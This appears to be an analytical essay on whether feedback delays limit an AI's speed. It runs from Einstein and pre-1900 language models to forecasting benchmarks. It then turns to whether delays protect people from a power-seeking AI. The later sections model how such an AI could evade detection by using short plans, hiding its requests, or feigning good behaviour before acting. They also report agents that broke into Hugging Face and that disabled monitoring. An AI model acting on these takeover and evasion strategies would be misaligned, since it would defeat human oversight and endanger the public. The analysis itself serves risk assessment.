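Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the need for data may limit how quickly an AI can do some things, but they expect the limit to be much weaker than it seems. They do not estimate how many tests an AI would still need to run.

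### What Einstein already had

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of an answer hidden in existing data is general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. British astronomers tested the theory on 29 May 1919 by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse, and found that the Sun bent the stars' light about as much as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares count the wait for this test as eight years and argue that it held up no real progress, because the theory already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit. They think scientists prefer new observations because people tend to fit theories to facts they already know, and that a more careful reasoner would not need this rule.

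The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of the bending that was half the correct size. He finished the theory in November 1915, so the correct prediction went untested for three and a half years. In 1914 a German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending at an eclipse, but the First World War began and Russia interned the astronomers. If they had succeeded, they would have found about twice the bending Einstein then expected, and he would have known that something was wrong a year before he worked it out. The wait for a measurement may therefore have slowed his work.

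Yudkowsky and Soares are right about Mercury, however. The finished equations gave a drift of 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) and contained no number that Einstein could adjust to fit, so by Bayes' rule the match was strong evidence for the theory, even though astronomers had measured the drift long before. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a faster civilisation could have tested the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. The test does take less than a day, but nobody had a satellite until 1957.

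Astronomers took about 150 years to collect the Mercury data. Urbain Le Verrier announced the drift in 1859 after analysing records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848. Einstein also relied on other old results, which Zahavy (2026) describes in *LLMs can’t jump*. The most important was that heavy and light objects fall equally fast. Over two centuries, the precision of tests of this improved from one part in a thousand (Newton) to one in ten million (Laplace) and one in a billion (Eötvös). James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism summed up decades of laboratory work by others. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the "ether", the substance thought to carry light, and did not detect it.

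Einstein needed few numbers, but each one came from a long series of experiments. He supplied the reasoning, and he was slow by the standard of an imagined AI. Zahavy describes how Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations in 1913 but dropped them, because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to find the error. Finding it required no new experiment, so a better thinker could have found it sooner. Most of the evidence was in print by the late 1880s, and such a thinker might have had the whole theory decades earlier.

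### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* makes a much stronger claim about how little data a great mind would need. The stars begin to flicker, and scientists on an Earth whose people are much cleverer than we are work out that the flickers encode pictures from another universe. The first picture contains about 4.2 million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple.

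Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit on how much can be learned from data. Each new bit can be expected to rule out no more than half of the remaining probability, so singling out one theory among a million equally likely ones takes at least 20 bits. One webcam picture contains millions of bits, so the limit does not seem very restrictive.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that almost none of those bits bear on the question. Newton's law of gravity says that any two masses attract each other, so two apples should pull on each other as well as fall. Take two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

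*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² = (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. If nothing else acted on the apples, each would move 1.3 billionths of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of a division error, but the argument still holds.) One pixel of a webcam might cover half a millimetre at that range, nearly 400,000 times the distance each apple would move. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it.

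The frames would seem to count against Newton's theory, because they show two apples falling side by side without drawing together. They would also fit many other theories. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to suppose that an object some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view was out of shot. More frames hardly help, because the two-thousandth frame of a fall adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

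According to titotal, the AI lacks an instrument that isolates one variable. When Henry Cavendish measured the force between masses in the 1790s, he used lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts. The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are even harder to see, and astronomers found them only with telescopes and centuries of records. titotal also admitted that the apple and grass illustrating the essay are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory, so an AI that deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

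Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would have relativity under consideration, though perhaps not as its leading theory, while titotal argues against the stronger claim that the AI would think relativity likely. titotal acknowledges the milder reading but thinks that writing down the equations, as a mathematician might while exploring curved geometry, achieves nothing. This is too dismissive, because someone has to think of a theory before any test can raise its odds.

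Once someone has thought of a theory, it could start at odds of 1:999,999 and still reach 99:1 after eight good tests like the battery team's. A mind already considering relativity would also know which tests to run. But it would still need the results of those tests, and three frames of an apple don't include any.

The story itself includes rounds of feedback. Two rival theories survive years of study of the first picture, and only the second picture, which arrives ten years later, decides between them. The third forces a major revision. Later the people on Earth read the aliens' physics papers and learn from experiments the aliens have already done. Their escape depends on someone mixing vials that arrive by post, the same single slow round as in the scenario Kelly criticized.

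### Language models that stop in 1900 or 1930

Researchers have begun to test whether later discoveries can be derived from older records. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Others call this the "Einstein test". *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on the first attempts.

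The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900, then described experiments to it such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, producing unconnected phrases that sounded like old physics books. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which already contains one of the main ideas of general relativity, so success there would have been only a partial rediscovery.

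*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. The researchers tested whether it could learn something invented later by showing it a few short computer programs and asking it to write new ones. It solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best answer, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

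Later knowledge keeps getting into these models. An earlier version of talkie could name laws that President Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the current one shows knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues blame misdated documents, as well as introductions and footnotes added later to old books. Modern transcription software can also insert modern facts into the text it copies. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of one of Hla's models, says that his standard version was trained on some text from after 1900, so he trained another without it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) attributes one leak to remnants of later cataloguing attached to the documents, and warns that later social values would be harder to detect than later facts. Later knowledge can also enter before training. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that the program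 that cuts text into tokens, if built from modern text, may treat a term as a single unit decades before the term was common.

Success in the Einstein test is therefore hard to trust, and failure proves little because these models are weak. Hla's has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and talkie has 13 billion. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others with 4 and 7 billion. Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT of 2022. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable, but they were all trained on Einstein's work.

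Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the way language models are built prevents them from getting from observations to new basic assumptions, though a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of his theory. An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gives this view some support. They trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different, wrong law for each planetary system. But 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a result Mullainathan called real conceptual progress. The AI combined ideas already in the mathematical literature with small new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of knowledge in mind, where the parts are in print but nobody has put them together.

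Testing an AI in an invented world can avoid the problem of leaked answers. ARIA (2026), a British government research funder, built an AI scientist called Albert that uses instruments to explore simulated environments with laws unlike our own, so no training text can contain the answers. Experiments of this kind could also measure how many tests a good reasoner needs to find a law, a number missing from the dispute.

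### Forecasting real events

Most plans depend more on what people and institutions will do than on the laws of physics. The best measure of an AI's prior beliefs about such behavior is its accuracy on questions about real events whose answers nobody can look up yet.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets a team of the best AI systems against a team of professional forecasters each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores below, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

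| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from chance. The best individuals still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals scored higher than every AI system.

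The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Several systems were statistically level with them, and one from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

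Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The institute last questioned superforecasters in 2024 and estimates how they would do now. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise do better. Many of the questions covered subjects with long data series, such as temperatures and football scores, and few covered new situations. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

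Some of the systems' accuracy may also come from the market prices they see. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A planner can use market prices too, but only for questions people are already betting on, and there is no public market on whether a particular supplier will accept an offer next week.

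Older claims that AI matches superforecasters often rest on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats these claims as unreliable because information about the outcome can leak into the forecast, which is also a problem for the Einstein test. The live tournaments avoid this problem.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that the systems' great advantage is research. In half an hour they can do what would take de Neufville a week. The company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, to learn the Pope's travel plans. This is how a better prior should look in practice, with the systems knowing more because they have read more of the existing record. Their remaining faults include overconfidence and missing connections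 that other forecasters would make.

There is much less evidence about how fast accuracy falls as the forecast horizon lengthens. Tournament questions mostly cover the next few weeks or months, because a five-year forecast takes five years to score. In a long study of human experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of their political forecasts fell towards chance at around five years. Chaos limits some forecasts, whether a human or an AI makes them.

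Levine and colleagues roughly measured foresight by calculating how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to their 1930 model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The leaked facts about the 1930s and 1940s probably make the early rise look gentler than it should. New vocabulary also raises the score, so it doesn't measure foresight alone.

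A result from simulated worlds suggests that more capable models do not always make better long-range forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 27 models on pairs of questions about the same worlds. On yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy. When the question asked for a range of numbers at a long horizon, the correlation was −0.42, and the models lost most on very high values. Decisions such as how much vaccine to order depend on numerical forecasts.

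Small errors also add up over a long plan. If an AI correctly predicts the result of each step 90 percent of the time, a ten-step plan has a 35 percent chance of finishing without a surprise. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance rises to 90 percent. Cutting the error rate tenfold would avoid most of the revisions, but it would be a large improvement for AI forecasters, which are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

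### What the records contain

Protein folding, the problem in the scenario Kelly criticized, shows how much an AI can learn from existing records. Since 1971, scientists have deposited the protein shapes they work out by experiment in a public database. A single shape could take months or years of work, and by 2020 the database held about 170,000. DeepMind trained its program AlphaFold on them, and within two years it had predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, many of them accurately enough to replace an experiment. Its starting knowledge came from half a century of slow experiments that nobody had to repeat.

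Records are most useful for things that stay the same. The laws of physics and chemistry are the same for every planner, and an old measurement of them is as good as a new one. Past cases, such as FDA letters, court judgments and the published history of failed drugs, help almost as much where institutions are stable. But a planner can't learn from records what nobody has measured. In 1900, a reader could learn about the drift of Mercury's orbit from books, but not about the salt in the soil of Mars.

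A rival's present intentions may exist only in a few people's heads or in private files. An AI that wants to know them has to ask, spy or wait, each of which takes time. The rival may also not have decided yet. Suppose a competitor has matched seven of the AI's last ten price cuts. The best estimate from those records is a 70 percent chance that it will match the next one, and more thought will not raise that to 99 percent. The AI learns the answer when the competitor responds.

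Existing data also lacks people's reactions to changes that have not happened yet. Before Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, it ran nearly 200,000 taste tests, and most people preferred the new drink. Customers then protested so strongly at losing the old one that the company brought it back after 79 days. The tests had measured taste accurately but not how people would feel when the old drink disappeared, because the company had never taken it away before.

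## Whether the delay protects people from an AI seeking power

Unlike most of the planners described so far, an AI that seeks power has opponents, who wait for the same courts, suppliers and factories. These waits limit its *absolute speed*, meaning how soon it can finish its plan. Whether it beats its opponents depends more on its *relative speed*, meaning how much more it can think and how many more corrections it can make than they can in the same period.

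### Equal waits, unequal sides

Suppose an AI and a team of people compete for control of the same market, and both wait equally long to learn whether a step worked. The people need 30 days to think between steps, and the AI needs almost none. In two years they complete these numbers of rounds:

| Wait per round | Rounds the AI completes | Rounds the people complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 730 | 23 |
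| 10 days | 73 | 18 |
| 60 days | 12 | 8 |
| 180 days | 4 | 3 |

The AI's lead is roughly 1 + *t*/*L*, the same ratio that limits how much faster thinking can speed up a plan. Longer waits shrink the lead, and people can remove it by doing their thinking during the waits. If each wait lasts at least 30 days, people who do this complete as many rounds as the AI.

People can still lose to the AI despite the delay. Suppose both sides want a better battery, each side tests one design at a time, each test takes 60 days, and whoever finds a working design first takes the market. Each of the people's designs has a 20 percent chance of working. The AI puts decades' worth of thought into each of its designs, which have a 40 percent chance. The AI then wins outright 62 percent of the time and the people 23 percent, and in the remaining 15 percent both succeed in the same round. If each test took a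 year, the odds would be the same, but the contest would last nearly two years on average instead of about four months.

The 40 percent is an assumption, and much of the dispute is about how large the real figure would be. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, doubt that forecasting world events is like chess, where heavy computation can give a machine a decisive speed advantage. They think trained teams with fairly simple tools can already get almost all the accuracy the data allow. The forecasting tournaments fit this view so far, since the best AI systems have matched professionals but not clearly beaten them. But an AI seeking power would also look for options that nobody had thought of. That search is closer to mathematics, where extra machine thinking has greatly improved results.

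People can also use AI themselves. In a 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan asked how an AI could have an edge in running a company if everyone else could use a copy of it. Cotra agreed that it would be competing against people with AI advisers, but thought those people might have to leave all the strategy to their advisers to keep up. If they insist on approving each decision, every round again includes the time they take to think. Narayanan described a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held about a decade earlier, in which programs attacked and defended computer systems without human help. The defences had to work in seconds instead of days or weeks, and he thinks defenders need that speed to have the advantage.

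Cotra worries that this remedy could fail because powerful AI systems with bad aims might cooperate against people instead of keeping one another in check.

### Long plans and the chance of getting caught

A long plan gives opponents more time to notice it. Suppose investigators are equally likely to discover an AI's operation on any given day, and take *D* months on average to do so. After that they need *R* months to stop it. If the plan takes *T* months and *T* is longer than *R*, the chance that they stop it in time is

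1 − e^(−(*T* − *R*)/*D*).

If the plan takes no longer than *R*, people have no chance of stopping it. When *D* is six months and *R* is four, they stop 96 percent of two-year plans, 74 percent of one-year plans, 28 percent of six-month plans and none that take four months or less. Better detection alone would not help with plans that short. Halving *D* leaves the chance of stopping a four-month plan at zero, while halving *R* raises it to 28 percent.

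When an AI gets feedback from people, they also tend to learn something about what it is doing. A supplier that refuses an odd request, for example, knows that somebody made it. A failed step may leave a record that an investigator can connect with the next step. Running many attempts at once reduces the rounds of feedback needed in other settings, but here it leaves many such records in the same month.

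*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) describes how time between escapes helps people even when there are several hostile AIs. Suppose one AI escapes from its developer and starts to copy itself and gather power, and later another does the same in a different country, with no contact between them. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if they are days apart, people face both at once.

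Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. This is why they pay little attention to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. They expect society to feel the effects gradually even if abilities jump, which gives people many chances to intervene. Narayanan told Cotra that safety should not depend on models being unable to escape. He argued that if weak models escape first, people can build defences that improve as the models do.

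They write that these limits "are (and should be)" external, which is both a description and a recommendation. Cells take time to divide regardless of what anyone decides, but a rule that a person must approve every large payment limits an AI only while companies keep the rule and check that it works.

### Plans with short loops

An AI that knows long plans are dangerous can look for short ones. When a plan consists of software, payments and messages, many results come back within seconds or hours. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. To interrupt a plan that short, people would have to discover it and respond within two and a half days.

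An intrusion falls far short of a takeover, however, because the owner of a computer system can close accounts, replace keys and restore old files. To keep power from people who want it back, an AI needs things they cannot simply switch off, such as its own electricity, chips and factories, or people who will obey it. Building these or winning people over takes the kind of slow rounds of real-world feedback that the AI was trying to avoid.

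But people may do the slow work of giving AI power themselves. Carlsmith expects that people will probably need powerful AI systems of their own to defend against a superhuman AI hacker or a military run by AI, so a growing share of power will pass through them. If companies and armies spent ten years installing AI in their operations, an AI that then turned against them would not need another ten years to take control of those operations.

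How soon that might happen is a main point of disagreement between Cotra and Narayanan. Narayanan expects companies to hand over work to AI gradually, over decades. Cotra fears that AI developers will use their systems almost entirely to build better AI until very late, so people outside the companies would see little change for a few years and then have little time to respond. AI research is mostly digital, which makes many of its feedback rounds short, and few outsiders can watch them. Cotra and Narayanan both wanted the companies to be more open about how they use AI internally.

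### Ignoring the rules

Some of the delays in earlier sections slow an AI only if it follows the rules that impose them. Amodei's forecast for biology assumes an "aligned" AI, meaning one that shares human values well enough not to break laws or harm people to get its way. He writes that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks", so his forecast is of little use for estimating how fast such an AI could act.

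Cotra makes a similar point about harmful uses. AI will take a long time to reach every job because the most cautious hospitals and law firms will be slow to adopt it. But a disaster can start in just one place, and regulation and public distaste don't slow criminals the way they slow hospitals. Narayanan replied that the world was in a fairly good position on cyberattacks and a terrible one on pandemics, though he thought governments should be spending heavily on the pandemic threat even without AI. He said he would be convinced that some level of ability was too dangerous to reach without precautions if the balance between attackers and defenders shifted towards attackers as AI improved. The break-in at Hugging Face was a successful attack on a real company, but one incident can't show which way the balance is moving.

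An AI that ignores the law escapes notice periods, licences and reviews. It still has to wait for deliveries, for chemical reactions and for people to decide. It also gives up things that help law-abiding organisations work quickly, since it can't sue a supplier who cheats it and its bank may freeze its account.

Hiding also takes time. A company that wants to know why a test failed can call the laboratory and ask. An AI that is trying to avoid discovery may have to ask indirectly, split an order among several sellers, or go without an answer. Its feedback then arrives later and contains less information, so it may need more rounds than an honest competitor to reach the same result. The number of extra rounds depends on how closely others are watching, and if sellers and banks check little, hiding slows the AI only slightly.

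### Waiting patiently

An AI could also accept the long waits and do nothing suspicious in the meantime. The detection formula uses the same chance of discovery for every day of a two-year plan, whatever the AI does that day. But an AI that behaves well for 23 months and acts only in the last month gives investigators much less to find.

An AI that waits to seek power may lose its chance. Suppose an attempt today would succeed with a probability of 10 percent, and each six months of useful work and growing trust add ten points. Suppose also that in each six months there is a 30 percent chance that its developer replaces it or a newer rival closes the opportunity. Its overall chance of success is 10 percent if it acts now, 14 percent if it plans to wait six months, 15 percent for a year and 14 percent for eighteen months, so it does best to wait a year. If the chance of being replaced or overtaken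 is 60 percent instead, waiting six months cuts the overall chance to 8 percent, so an AI determined to try would do so at once, with a 90 percent chance of failure.

Fast replacement therefore encourages AIs to make early, clumsy attempts to gain power, which would warn people. An AI that loses more by failing than by being replaced would not try at all. Replacement is fast in late 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that the leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

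Replacement matters less to an AI whose successor has the same goals. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, so one generation already helps build the next. If an AI could pass on its goals, or if the same training produced the same goals each time, a patient AI would lose little by waiting for a stronger successor to seek power.

### How long people take to notice and respond

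Two incidents from the summer of 2026 give rough values for *D* and *R*.

On 18 July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not find out for more than two months. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip.

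The tip does not seem to have taken up police time, and in Mitchell's account nobody had a strong reason to look for it sooner. A larger action would probably have attracted attention faster, but a patient AI would want its preparations to look as unimportant as the tip did.

People noticed the Hugging Face intrusion much sooner. The institutional response came in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days since disclosure |
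|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the intrusion | 0 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report and describes new safeguards | 36 |
| September | California's attorney general announces an investigation | |
| 30 September | The attorney general's office serves a subpoena | 71 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |

The first date comes from Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, and the others from Xinhua. The state is seeking court-ordered changes in how OpenAI works, penalties and the surrender of profits. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July.

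So the four months measure how long a state took to seek new rules for a developer, not how long it took to stop the agents, since the intrusion had ended long before. An AI's opponents respond at different speeds. Engineers can cut off a machine in minutes once they know about it, a company can change its procedures in weeks, and a government needs months to bring a case that a court may take years to decide. A quick technical response is enough if the AI runs on computers that its developer controls. If it has spread to other people's computers in several countries, somebody has to persuade or compel the owners, and the slower institutions matter more.

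For outsiders, *D* includes both the time a company takes to find a problem and the time it then takes to tell them. Xinhua reports that California's complaint puts the number of times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing at more than 80. The company had admitted this total to investigators but had told the public about only 27 of the cases. Boone adds that the attorney general cited an October report in which OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

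People can shorten these response times by agreeing beforehand who may shut down what, just as vaccine makers saved months by preparing in advance. But the models change in the meantime. Amodei noted in June that four years earlier AI could barely write a coherent line of code. A rule that takes two years to pass would arrive halfway through a change of that size.

### One attempt on each side

Both people and the AI may have to succeed on the first try. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that this is true for people dealing with superintelligence, an AI vastly smarter than any human. They can recover from many small mistakes, but if they build an AI that is able to kill everyone and have misjudged what it wants, they will not get to use what they learn.

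One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which could receive new software by radio so that engineers on Earth could fix faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. An AI that interfered with its developers' ability to monitor or retrain it would likewise leave them unable to correct its faults.

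His example of a fast opponent is the German attack on France in May 1940. French commanders had fortified much of their border but left gaps, including the forested Ardennes. They calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, enough time to bring up troops. The Germans organised the crossing carefully, kept French aircraft away, and were through before the defenders could respond. The invasion was gradual, and the French could watch it happen, but they had no time to rebuild their defences. In the terms used above, France's *R* was longer than Germany's *T*.

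Yudkowsky grants that tests on weaker AI systems teach something, but he doubts that they teach enough, because a weak AI that reasons well knows that an attempt to take power would fail. Its good behavior therefore doesn't show how a stronger AI would act, just as lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

In the discussion under the essay, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agrees that there will be critical tries but thinks work with weaker AIs can substantially lower the risk of each. People can use weaker AIs to study alignment, strengthen defences and do useful research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems and how closely those resemble the stronger ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky's writing does not engage with the most plausible reasons to expect such preparation to work. Neither the essay nor the discussion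 gives an estimate that would settle the matter.

Carlsmith ties the idea of a first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage. People face this try when some AI, or some group of AIs, could for the first time disempower everyone if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AIs choose. People can put off that moment by keeping power spread widely enough that no single AI could win, and by limiting the channels through which AIs might coordinate. Carlsmith thinks it is realistic to keep any single AI from reaching this position, but much harder to keep all of them together from reaching it. He also points out that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, after practising on similar problems with lower stakes.

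The AI has a similar problem, since it would have to rely on reasoning, simulation and small-scale practice for its first takeover attempt. Yudkowsky lists what NASA had when it launched the Mars Observer probe, including experience with earlier probes, ground tests, exact physical laws and extensive careful thought. Engineers still lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Human opponents are harder to predict than a spacecraft's fuel system. If an AI predicted each step correctly 99 percent of the time, a fifty-step plan would run into at least one surprise about two times in five. A company could revise its plan after a surprise, but the same surprise might expose an AI's secret plan.

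However, the two sides differ in three respects, two of which favour the AI. The AI can choose when to act, while people may not know that a critical try has begun, as Carlsmith notes. Yudkowsky says that the best engineers in unforgiving fields attempt only what is straightforward enough to work. An AI with that discipline would wait until victory looked easy. A single loss may also be final for people, whereas a later AI can try again after an earlier one fails.

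People can learn from an AI's failed attempts to gain power. Suppose an AI makes ten attempts, one after another, and each has a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the total falls to about 19 percent. But people need time to respond. If they take four months to respond and all ten attempts come within one month, the total stays at 65 percent. A delay that spaces out the attempts can therefore help people even if the delay itself doesn't make any one attempt less likely to succeed.

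### Adding delay on purpose

Some proposals would lengthen the delays in AI research, which are now short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower gains in ability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to help build later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

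Researchers can keep using the previous model during the waits, so the waits slow progress less than one might expect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might develop. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the Project's own estimates. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. All these figures come from one family of models with wide uncertainty, but a delay of 126 days is about as long as California took to sue.

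The wait also has to be long enough to reveal the problems people are looking for. Anthropic reported the Philadelphia tip after 81 days, so the police would have learned of it during a 90-day wait but not during a 60-day one. Deliberate testing should find problems sooner than chance does, though some take time to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, because faults in long tasks, memory or large groups of agents are harder to trigger in a short test. An outside auditor would record a fingerprint of each version of the model so that a company could not secretly test one version and use another. The auditor could release a model early in an emergency, for instance to counter another model that was already causing damage.

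Amodei thinks stopping development is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Slower progress would also give an AI already in use more time before a newer one overtook it, so people would need to spend some of the extra time examining the models they already rely on.
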